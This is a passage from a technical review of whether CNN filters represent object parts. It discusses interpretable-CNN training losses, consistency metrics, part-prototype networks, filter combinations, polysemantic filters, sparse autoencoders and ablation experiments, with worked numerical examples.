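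They also trained networks with the mask but without the filter loss. On PASCAL-Part, VGG-16's instability was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with both, so the filter loss did not improve the main result. It did help in the first of the two modified layers, where average instability was 0.139 for the ordinary network, 0.134 with the mask and 0.126 with both. It also made filters more selective for one class. With one version of the classification loss, VGG-16's filters responded about 12 times as strongly to their own class as to others when trained with both, and three times as strongly with the mask alone. There is much better evidence that the filter loss produces filters for one class and one place than that it produces filters for one part.

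### Groups of filters that agree

ICNN's templates all have the same shape, so its filters respond to compact, roughly round areas. Sky, grass and long tails don't fit such a template. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) removes the templates. In its compositional CNN, a filter may respond to an object part or to an image region without a definite shape, such as the background. The loss compares the filters with each other instead of comparing each feature map with a template.

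The algorithm divides a layer's filters into $K$ groups. The similarity between filters $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\rho_{ij}+1,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between their feature maps over all the training images. The similarity ranges from 0 for filters with opposite responses to 2 for filters that always rise and fall together at the same positions. The loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{similarity of the filters in group } k \text{ to each other}}{\text{similarity of the filters in group } k \text{ to all filters}}.$$

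Consider four filters, A, B, C and D. A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do C and D, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. In the group {A, B}, each filter has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1.8 with the other, which adds up to 7.6. Their similarities to C and D add another 4, so the ratio is $7.6/11.6\approx0.66$. If the algorithm had grouped A with C, the ratio would be $6/11.6\approx0.52$. The loss is therefore lower when the correlated filters are grouped together.

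Training alternates between two steps. With the network fixed, a standard clustering method finds the best groups of filters. With the groups fixed, training makes filters in the same group more alike and filters in different groups less alike. The usual classification loss keeps the network accurate during this step. For tasks with several classes, another loss term encourages each group to respond to only a few classes.

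Shen and colleagues argue that the filters in a group verify each other, which makes the pattern they represent stable. But filters can be perfectly correlated and still respond to different things in different images. This happens if every filter in a group fires on the head of one bird and the tail of the next, or if two identical filters respond to both wheels and dinner plates. Like ICNN, the compositional CNN has no term in its loss that compares what a filter responds to in different images.

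### Inconsistency and diversity

Shen and colleagues therefore measured consistency separately. They divided each photograph into a few labelled concepts. For a bird, these were the head, torso, legs, tail and background. For each filter, they calculated the share $P_j$ of its active pixels that fell on concept $j$. The filter's inconsistency is the entropy of these shares:

$$H=-\sum_j P_j\log P_j.$$

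A filter whose active pixels are all on heads has an inconsistency of 0. The inconsistency rises to 0.33 if 90 per cent of the pixels are on heads and 10 per cent on the background, and to 1.61 if the pixels are spread evenly over the five concepts.

This score doesn't penalise a filter for covering only part of a head or for missing most heads, so it suits filters for unnamed parts better than IoU does. But a filter that responds to grass in one photograph and a parked car in another also gets a perfect score, since both are background.

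Diversity is the share of pixels that at least a fifth of the layer's filters cover. The name is misleading because the metric measures coverage. If every filter were active over the entire image, diversity would be 1, although all the filters would be doing the same thing. The definition suits a layer with five groups of equal size, because a region covered by a single group then counts. Shen and colleagues used five groups for most of their single-class networks, but 16 for those trained on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs, and for tasks with several classes. With 16 equal groups, four would have to cover a region for it to count, so a network in which each group had its own region would have a diversity of 0.

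Lowering the activation threshold makes each filter cover more pixels, which raises diversity but usually makes the filter less consistent. Shen and colleagues therefore varied the threshold and compared networks at equal diversity. Compositional CNNs had lower inconsistency than both ordinary networks and ICNNs. Their filters also covered more of the image than ICNN filters, which were mostly active in small areas.

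They were also more accurate than ICNNs in most comparisons:

| Task and network | Ordinary | ICNN | Compositional CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal at a time, VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| One animal at a time, ResNet-18 | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| One animal at a time, DenseNet-121 | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

In the last row, however, ICNN's improvement with several classes didn't carry over to the compositional CNN, which was less accurate than the ordinary network for three of the four architectures tested. The VGG-16 comparison may not be entirely fair, because the ICNN figures are the same as those in the 2017 paper, while Shen and colleagues say they added batch normalization to their own VGG-16.

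### Are ordinary filters no better than chance?

Shen and colleagues shuffled an ordinary network's feature maps between photographs to find out what a completely inconsistent filter would score. They then compared a filter's response to one bird with the labelled parts of another. The inconsistency of the ordinary filters was close to that of the shuffled maps. Shen and colleagues conclude that, by this measure, ordinary filters are not significantly more consistent than random features.

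Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with two results from the earlier experiments, which shuffled feature maps could not have produced. People who had seen a filter's top photographs could predict its response to new ones about 80 per cent of the time, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a single filter that detected people's heads with an AP of 58 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that entropy doesn't allow for the size of the concepts. Compare a filter that fires at random with one that strongly prefers heads:

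| Concept | Share of the image, and of the random filter's active pixels | Share of the head filter's active pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 60% | 10% |
| Torso | 25% | 10% |
| Head | 10% | 60% |
| Legs | 3% | 10% |
| Tail | 2% | 10% |
| **Inconsistency** | **1.07** | **1.23** |

The head filter is six times as likely as chance to fire on a head, but its inconsistency is higher than the random filter's, because the large background lowers the random filter's score.

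Averaging also hides exceptions. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that 18 of 256 filters respond to parts for an average class, and the other 238 would dominate an average over all of them. A filter that responds to feathers wherever they appear will be active on the head, the torso and the tail, so it counts as inconsistent even though it always responds to the same thing.

Shuffling the maps between photographs also preserves where each filter usually fires. In photographs cropped around an animal, the torso tends to be near the middle, so a filter that usually fires there will still fire on the torso after its map has been moved to another photograph. The shuffled maps therefore measure how well a filter can score from its typical position alone. If an ordinary filter scores no better, we can learn little from its average response about four or five large regions beyond what we could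 learn from its position. This is a weakness, but it doesn't rule out individual part filters.

The same baseline would be even more useful for the trained networks. If someone shuffled ICNN's feature maps and part interpretability stayed close to 0.770, most of that score would come from the position of the peaks. A sharp drop would be much better evidence that the filters respond to parts.

*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) provides independent evidence that ordinary training doesn't make filters very consistent. Its method looks for landmarks using the filters of a network that has never been given their positions. Many of these filters learned only noise, and even those that responded to one specific pattern did so inconsistently. Filters with stronger activations tended to be more selective, so the method keeps the most active filters for each image.

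### Filters for a whole class

Another approach trains filters to be selective for a class without requiring them to respond to a part. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, gave each filter in the last convolutional layer a gate for every class, with a value between 0 and 1. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each filter's output by its gate for the photograph's true class. If a filter's gate for "plane" is 0, the network has to recognise planes without that filter. A penalty keeps most gates near 0, so each filter ends up serving one or a few classes. The other training rounds and the finished network don't use gates.

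Unlike ICNN, this method lets similar classes share a filter, so the same filter could respond to wheels on both cars and lorries. Gated training changed accuracy little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy rose from 91.7 to 91.9 per cent, and on ImageNet it fell from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent.

Liang and colleagues also used single filters to locate animals in PASCAL VOC photographs. For cats, the average IoU between a filter's active region and the box around the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47. A closer match to the whole animal helps in locating cats, but it would be a fault in a filter for cats' ears. A filter can meet a strict standard of selectivity for "cat" and still respond to every part of the cat. Shen and colleagues likewise object that filters for a class cannot represent finer patterns such as parts.

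### Testing for the same part in different images

Part-prototype networks are designed to explain a classification by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. A prototype is a list of numbers, one for each feature map, and the network finds the position where the activations are most similar to it. A prototype therefore combines many filters but, like a part filter, it is supposed to pick out the same part in every image.

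Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested this claim using the 15 labelled points in CUB-200-2011. In every test photograph of a prototype's own species, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the prototype's strongest response and noted which labelled points lay inside. A prototype counts as consistent if the same point is in the box in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. The network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

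ProtoPNet, the first network of this kind, scored between 15.1 and 31.6 per cent, depending on the convolutional network it was built on. At least two thirds of its prototypes did not reliably pick out the same part, even though its design is based on the assumption that each one represents a part. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly supported this assumption with a few example images.

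The test is still fairly lenient for small parts. Several of the 15 points are close together on the head, so a prototype that alternated between the beak and the crown could pass because the eye was always in the box. The test also covers only one species at a time, so it doesn't show what else a prototype responds to. But it compares responses across images, unlike the losses of ICNN and the compositional CNN.

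Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled points in the box stayed the same after they added faint noise to the photograph. For ProtoPNet, they did between 54 and 60 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues then added a loss that keeps the spatial layout of deep feature maps similar to that of earlier ones, so that a response is more likely to lie over whatever caused it. They also stopped prototypes from affecting the scores of other species, because otherwise a prototype for the wing of one sparrow species must not respond to the almost identical wing of another. With both changes, and some adjustments to ProtoPNet itself, consistency rose to between 56.5 and 72.0 per cent.

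Accuracy also rose, from 79.2 to 84.0 per cent with ResNet-34, compared with 82.3 per cent for an ordinary network without prototypes. A network can therefore learn consistent parts without losing accuracy, although ICNN did lose accuracy when it learned one class at a time.

Later papers use these tests. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods on four convolutional networks. *Tell me why* (2025) applies the tests to FunnyBirds, a dataset with precise part labels, which avoids some of the uncertainty of hand-placed points.

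The newest designs also aim to separate parts with fewer added losses. *OPAL* (Carretero et al., 2026) assigns each prototype a fixed direction at right angles to all the others and makes the prototypes compete for positions in the image. The paper reports that this is enough to isolate discriminative parts without part labels or extra loss terms to keep the prototypes apart. However, a discriminative region can help identify a species and still may not match anything people would call a part.

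*DisParQ* (2026) tests this with people. Its prototypes come from a network trained without labels. Participants rated how consistently each prototype captured the same part, then chose which of four regions in a new image matched the prototype. They chose correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

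## Whether one filter is the right thing to interpret

A prototype combines all the filters in a layer, but most claims about parts in ordinary networks concern one filter at a time. Single filters are convenient to study because each layer has a fixed set of them. However, the next layer can use any weighted combination of filters, called a direction. Ordinary training doesn't require each part to have its own filter, so a part could be spread over several filters, and one filter could respond to several parts.

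### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single units have any special status. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer produces for image $x$. The images that activate unit $i$ most are those with the largest $\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ has a weight of 1 for unit $i$ and 0 for all others. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a list of random weights, $v$, and looked at the images with the largest $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$.

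The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and one unit picked out digits with a diagonal stroke. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in the individual units.

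This evidence is weak because it rests on judging a few top images by eye, with no reported score. The top images for almost any direction may also look alike. If a layer produces similar activations for similar photographs, and a photograph of a terrier happens to have the highest value for $v$, other photographs of terriers will have high values too. The top images would then share a theme even if $v$ had no special connection with terriers.

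Bau and colleagues made the comparison with labelled regions instead. They took the 256 filters in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to one another, which amounts to rotating the layer's activations. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if filters were no better than random directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues later found a significant fall in both of the networks whose activations they rotated.

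The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output, $g$ is the rest of the network and $Q$ is the rotation, then

$$g\big(Q^{\mathsf T}(Qf(x))\big)=g(f(x)).$$

The rotated network therefore classifies every image exactly as before but has a fifth as many detectors. So we can't determine from a network's accuracy whether its filters are interpretable.

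One likely reason filters are special is that ReLU acts on each one separately. A network can remove a filter's weak responses by making them negative, which ReLU then sets to zero, but it has no equally simple way to do this for a combination of filters.

The experiment shows that filters match Broden's concepts better than random directions do, but not that they are the best directions. Suppose the ideal direction for wheels combines four filters with a weight of 0.5 each. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each of the four filters has a similarity of 0.5 with the wheel direction. A random direction in the space of 256 filters typically has a similarity of about 0.06, and even the closest of 256 random directions would usually stay below 0.2. The four filters would therefore match wheels much better than the random directions,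 although none of them is the best wheel detector. Bau and colleagues themselves say that a concept often aligns with a combination of several filters.

### Learning a direction for each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi looked for good combinations of filters instead of random ones. They reasoned that a network may need far more concepts for a complex scene than a layer usually has filters, so at least some concepts must share filters. For example, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. This is a good argument against every concept having its own filter. But the network may not need all of these concepts in one layer, and wheels could still have their own filter even if most concepts don't.

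For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi learned one weight per filter. They first turned each feature map into a map of ones and zeros by keeping the top 0.5 per cent of the filter's activations. If $b_k$ is the value for filter $k$ at some position, and $w_k$ is its weight, the prediction is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k b_k\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position counts as part of the concept if the result is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. In the earlier example, filter A fires on wheels and plates, and filter B fires on plates only. With a weight of 2 for A and −3 for B, the sum is 2 on a wheel and −1 on a plate, so the combination marks only the wheel.

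Training adjusted the weights to match the labelled regions in one set of images, and Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU on another. They chose the best single filter on the same training images. They also learned weights for a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains the concept at all. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in AlexNet:

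| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's region | 92% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 88% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small regions. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of filters in the fifth layer, the IoU for object parts peaked at about eight filters, compared with 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. They attribute the decline for parts beyond that peak to unstable training, so eight is only a rough guide to how many filters encode a part.

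The combinations were also more consistent across images. The best single filter for dogs had an IoU of zero on many photographs of dogs, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The combination gave a recognisable outline for most of them.

Part of this advantage may come from area. Suppose a head covers 4,000 pixels and each filter is active on 500 of them. The best possible IoU for one filter is 0.125, even if it never fires outside the head. Eight such filters that fire on different pieces of the head can together reach an IoU of 1. Each of them might detect an ear or an eye very well, so needing eight filters for "head" doesn't prove that none of them represents a part. Area may also be why colours, which often cover large regions, need the most filters.

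The learned directions also depend on the task. When they were trained to mark regions, the direction closest to "wheel" was "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, higher than the 0.81 between "dog" and "cat". When they were trained to decide whether a concept is present, the closest to "wheel" was "headlight", at 0.66, and "bicycle" was at 0.52. The weights for marking wheels were trained only on images that contain wheels, so they were never penalised for responding to a plate in a kitchen. It is hard to say which of the two directions represents wheels, or whether the one close to "bicycle" distinguishes wheels from bicycles.

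Fong and Vedaldi also found that the same filter was often the best for several concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable in the fifth layer, because they chose the best filter for each of 682 concepts from only 256 filters. A shared filter does not necessarily mix unrelated things. One of their examples was best understood as a filter for the torsos of farm animals, and it helped to mark sheep, horses and cows.

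Single filters are still a useful guide to the combinations. For 82 per cent of the concepts in the fifth layer, filters with a higher IoU tended to get larger positive weights. Someone who tests filters one by one will therefore find many of the important ones but miss those like filter B, which help by cancelling false alarms.

### Parts as patterns of activation

Net2Vec needs labels to learn a direction. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* had already looked for combinations without them in 2015, using the idea of population coding. In a population code, the pattern of activation over many units carries the information. Suppose three filters respond as follows:

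| Image region | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Clock | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Every filter responds equally to two of the three things, but the three patterns of activation across the filters are easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore took the activations of all the filters at each position and grouped similar patterns into clusters. According to Fong and Vedaldi's summary, the clusters detected parts better than single filters did. The later study of vehicles by Wang and colleagues found the same.

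### Several parts in one filter

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, addressed the opposite problem, that one filter can respond to several parts. In a photograph of a horse, a filter's feature map may have one peak on the head, another on the neck, and others caused by textures or noise. They wanted to sort these peaks by part without using part labels.

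Their explanatory graph relies on position. If a peak marks a part, filters in a higher layer should respond to neighbouring parts at a fairly constant distance. The method gives each filter a fixed number of nodes, each meant to stand for one part, and links every node to 15 nodes in the layer above. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, explain how a linked node predicts a part's position:

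$$\text{expected position of } V=\mu_V-\mu_{V'}+p_{V'}.$$

Here $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions of the part and its neighbour, and $p_{V'}$ is the neighbour's position in this photograph. Suppose a horse's ear is usually at (45, 25) and its face at (50, 40). If the face is at (80, 60) in a new photograph, the ear should be near (75, 45). A peak close to that point can count as the ear, while a peak far away belongs to another node or to a component reserved for noise. Training alternates between assigning peaks to nodes and adjusting the nodes' positions and links.

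Location instability measures how much the distance to labelled landmarks varies. On photographs of birds, it was 0.140 for VGG-16's filters and 0.064 for the nodes. For ResNet-50, it was 0.133 for the filters and 0.085 for the nodes. But the method chooses peaks for their stable positions, so it should do well on this measure.

Finding a labelled part is a better test. Zhang and colleagues used three labelled heads per animal to choose relevant nodes, then used those nodes to locate the head in new photographs. The average error for six animals in PASCAL-Part was 0.177, compared with 0.244 for the best alternative, but several alternatives did better for cows. The test also combines many nodes, so it doesn't show that any one of them represents the head.

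Zhang and colleagues set the number of nodes in advance, at 20 or 40 for each VGG-16 filter, so we can't use the graph to count the parts a filter responds to. Two nodes, one for an ear and one for a neck, can belong to the same filter and have equally strong peaks. Only the surrounding responses then distinguish the two parts, so a filter's response represents the ear only in a particular arrangement with other responses.

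### More concepts than filters

Some filters respond to neighbouring parts of one animal, such as a horse's head and neck, but polysemantic filters respond strongly to things with no apparent connection. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter near the end of ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Even an image synthesised to activate this filter shows parts of both.

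Hesse and colleagues mention two possible causes. A network might have enough filters for all its concepts but store the concepts along directions that don't line up with individual filters, in which case the right rotation would recover them. Or it might store more concepts than it has filters, which researchers call superposition. No rotation can then give each concept its own axis, because there are too few axes.

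The population code above had three filters for three things. With four filters, a similar code has room for six:

| Image region | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hoof | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every filter is polysemantic. Filter 1, for example, responds to wheels, beaks and windows. The next layer can still detect wheels by adding the outputs of filters 1 and 2 and subtracting those of filters 3 and 4, which gives 2 for a wheel, −2 for a clock and 0 for everything else.

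The code fails when some concepts appear together. A wheel and a clock at the same position give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do a beak and a hoof, so the next layer can't distinguish the two pairs. This matters little if such pairs are rare, which is why Hesse and colleagues expect superposition mainly among concepts that seldom occur together, such as a beak and a car's wing mirror.

Superposition would explain why unrelated things share a filter, but a polysemantic filter doesn't prove superposition, since storing concepts along rotated directions would also produce one. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis.

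### Splitting a filter by its inputs

A filter's activation depends on the filters in the layer below, so researchers can calculate how much each of those contributed to a response. If clocks and cauliflowers activate the same filter through different lower-layer filters, these contributions may be enough to tell the two apart.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to ResNets. For each of the 100 images that activated a filter most, they calculated how much every filter in the layer below contributed to that activation. They then divided the images into two clusters, grouping images with similar contributions. One filter's images separated into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and boars. Each cluster acts as a "virtual" filter, and a new image belongs to the cluster whose typical contributions are closest to its own.

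Dreyer and colleagues checked the clusters by using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how similar the image patches in each cluster were. Clustering by contributions worked better than clustering by all of the layer's activations. When one filter responded to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also changed with the aeroplanes or boats in the picture, which had nothing to do with that filter's response. However, asking for two clusters produces two for every filter, even those described as responding to one thing. Dreyer and colleagues say that tests with people would be valuable.

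Hesse and colleagues replaced each polysemantic filter in the network with two new ones, plus a third that corrects for anything counted twice, so the network's output stays the same. On average, each new filter's activation was 114 or 125 per cent of the original on its own class and slightly below zero on the other. Because the method uses class labels to find what to separate, it can separate a filter's responses to a clock and a cauliflower, but not its responses to a dog's head and the same dog's paw.

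Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. Their method finds clusters of contributions, as PURE does, but estimates how many there are and then divides the filter's weights between them. Suppose that a filter has three inputs with weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first matters for clocks, the second for cauliflowers and the third equally for both:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Result for a clock that activates inputs 1 and 3 |
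|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Clock subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cauliflower subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The subunits' results always add up to the original filter's sum, so the split can't harm the network's accuracy. Bağcı and colleagues tested it mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer. Splitting raised the score for similarity among a unit's top images from 36 to 65, and the score for how well one description predicts a unit's activation over the whole dataset from 10 to 34. The second improvement is more convincing because it doesn't depend only on the strongest responses.

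All of these methods assume that different inputs indicate different concepts, which can be wrong. A good wheel filter might have one input for wheels seen from the side and another for wheels seen at an angle. Splitting it would give two filters that each miss many wheels, whereas combining the views made the original consistent across images. The filter for car wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found may well have different inputs for wheels and paws, but finding them would not tell us whether the filter represents one thing or three.

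### Sparse autoencoders

Splitting filters one at a time can't recover a concept that is spread over several of them. Sparse autoencoders look for directions in the whole layer, and they can find more directions than there are filters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time.

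The wheel in the table of six things has activations (1, 1, 0, 0). If every direction has length 1, the autoencoder could describe the wheel exactly in two ways. It could use one feature for filter 1 and another for filter 2, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also use a single feature that points equally along both filters, with a strength of about 1.41. The second description has a smaller penalty because its total strength is lower, so training favours a wheel feature.

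In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Researchers had already found filters in this network that respond to curves at particular angles, but there were gaps between some of the angles. The autoencoders produced features that filled several of these gaps, so the network apparently could detect those curves by combining filters. Another filter, which earlier researchers could not categorise, separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns.

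A third filter responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder produced one feature for each orientation and another that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the choice of $\lambda$ affects which features a researcher finds.

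Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, which makes her descriptions more reliable than those based only on the images that activate a filter most strongly. She presents them as examples, not as a systematic test. They concern curves, textures and boundaries, so they don't show that the method can recover object parts.

Even a group of filters may not contain a whole feature. The later layers that Gorton studied have several branches with filters of different sizes, and she first trained an autoencoder on one branch of each. When she trained on all the branches of one layer together, no feature belonged entirely to the branch with five-by-five filters. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

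### Are the recovered features more meaningful?

A low penalty doesn't guarantee that a feature corresponds to one thing. Suppose filter 1 detects tyres, filter 2 detects tarmac, and both fire whenever a car is on a road. The activations are again (1, 1, 0, 0), and the autoencoder again lowers its penalty by 0.59 by using one feature instead of two. It would produce the same feature whether the two filters together encode wheels or each encodes something of its own. Telling these cases apart would require images of tyres without tarmac and tarmac without tyres, as it would for a single filter.

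Two autoencoders trained on the same activations may also learn different features if they start from different random points. Bağcı and colleagues measured 87 per cent similarity between runs for an autoencoder designed to be stable, and less for the other autoencoders they tested, compared with 92 per cent for DUNE. In listing the method's difficulties, Hesse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. If features from an untrained network can look interpretable, then finding such features is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept.

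Autoencoders lose information too. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's activations with each autoencoder's approximation, classification accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent to between 77.6 and 82.9 per cent for all but one. The exception kept almost all the accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original units. A feature may therefore be easy to describe partly because the autoencoder left out whatever didn't fit.

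Someone also has to work out what each feature responds to, usually from the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that this works only for features that respond to a particular place in the image. The older problems with relying on top-activating images also apply.

Allowing any direction also makes it easier to find a match by accident. A layer with 256 filters has only 256 single-filter candidates for a wheel detector, but it has infinitely many directions. Given 20 images with wheels and 20 without, some combination of the 256 filters will almost certainly separate them perfectly, and this would be true even if the labels had been assigned at random. Testing the combination on new images is the only way to tell whether it has anything to do with wheels. In Net2Vec's test of whether a concept was present, combinations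 of fifth-layer filters did worse than a single filter for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training examples.

The tests for single filters also work for directions, because a direction produces a feature map just as a filter does. A researcher could compare filters, DUNE subunits and autoencoder features with the outlines in PASCAL-Part, using new images and the same active area for each. Testing the same number of features from an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from having more candidates. Gorton's examples and PURE's comparison with CLIP can't answer this question, because neither measures how well a feature matches a labelled part. If the recovered features found more wheels with fewer false alarms than filters did, that would be good evidence that researchers had been studying the wrong unit, but it wouldn't show whether the features detect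 wheels or dark round shapes near the ground.

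## Whether the network uses the filter for the part

A filter can pick out every wheel in a collection of photographs and still have no effect on the output, because the later layers may not use it. The causal test is to change the filter and see which outputs change. If a network that classifies vehicles uses a filter to detect wheels, removing the filter should lower the scores for cars and bicycles and leave the score for boats about the same. If removing a filter lowers the scores for every class equally, the filter probably does something more general.

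Researchers usually remove a filter by ablation, setting its feature map to zero and running the rest of the network as before. Ablation can test whether a filter has the functional role that Freiesleben requires of a representation. But the results depend on whether researchers measure the network's overall accuracy or its accuracy on particular classes.

### Overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than other units. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the network's error rose on test images, and compared the rise with the unit's class selectivity (the mean activation index described earlier).

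Selective units were not especially important. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective filter tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers, where part filters are most likely. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may be misleading.

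However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much the network uses a specialised filter. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a filter that the network needs for only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Specialisation explains small drops in accuracy less well for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the photographs.

### Accuracy on particular classes

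Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class separately. They removed single filters from versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of images of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in AlexNet's fifth layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

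These figures are consistent, since an average fall of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Removing another filter, which responded to waterfalls, halved the network's accuracy on waterfalls and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. The example closest to an object part is a wheel filter in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Wheels are important in all three of the classes where removing this filter reduced accuracy most.

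For more than half of the fifth-layer filters, removing the filter lowers accuracy on at least one scene class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, since the worst of 365 classes will show a noticeable drop even if the filter has no systematic effect. Suppose that removing a filter changes whether the network is right on 20 of the 200 test photographs in each class, for better or worse at random. The net change then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}/200$, or 2.2 points, and the worst class will typically lose six or seven. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by also removing random directions, which are equally subject to chance. The worst-affected class lost less than it did when they removed filters.

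They then tried to predict which class removing a filter would harm most, using only the filter's IoU with each Broden concept. They fitted the predictor on three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others, where it was right for 39 per cent of the filters. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right for 0.3 per cent. Labels based on overlap therefore contain some information about how the network uses a filter.

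Freiesleben finds these effects unconvincing, since he puts the average loss at only about 8 per cent of class performance. But the losses grow when several filters are removed together. Zhou and colleagues searched for the filters whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Removing the top five lowered accuracy by about 28 per cent and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random filters made almost no difference. However, they chose the filters without regard to what they respond to, so the result doesn't test Freiesleben's guess that a network could lose all of its "airplane" filters with little effect.

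### Snow, mountains and ski resorts

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed larger groups of filters from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, which has 512 filters. They ranked the filters by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of a class in the training photographs, then tested the network on new photographs with groups of filters removed. For ski resorts, the top four filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

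| Filters removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

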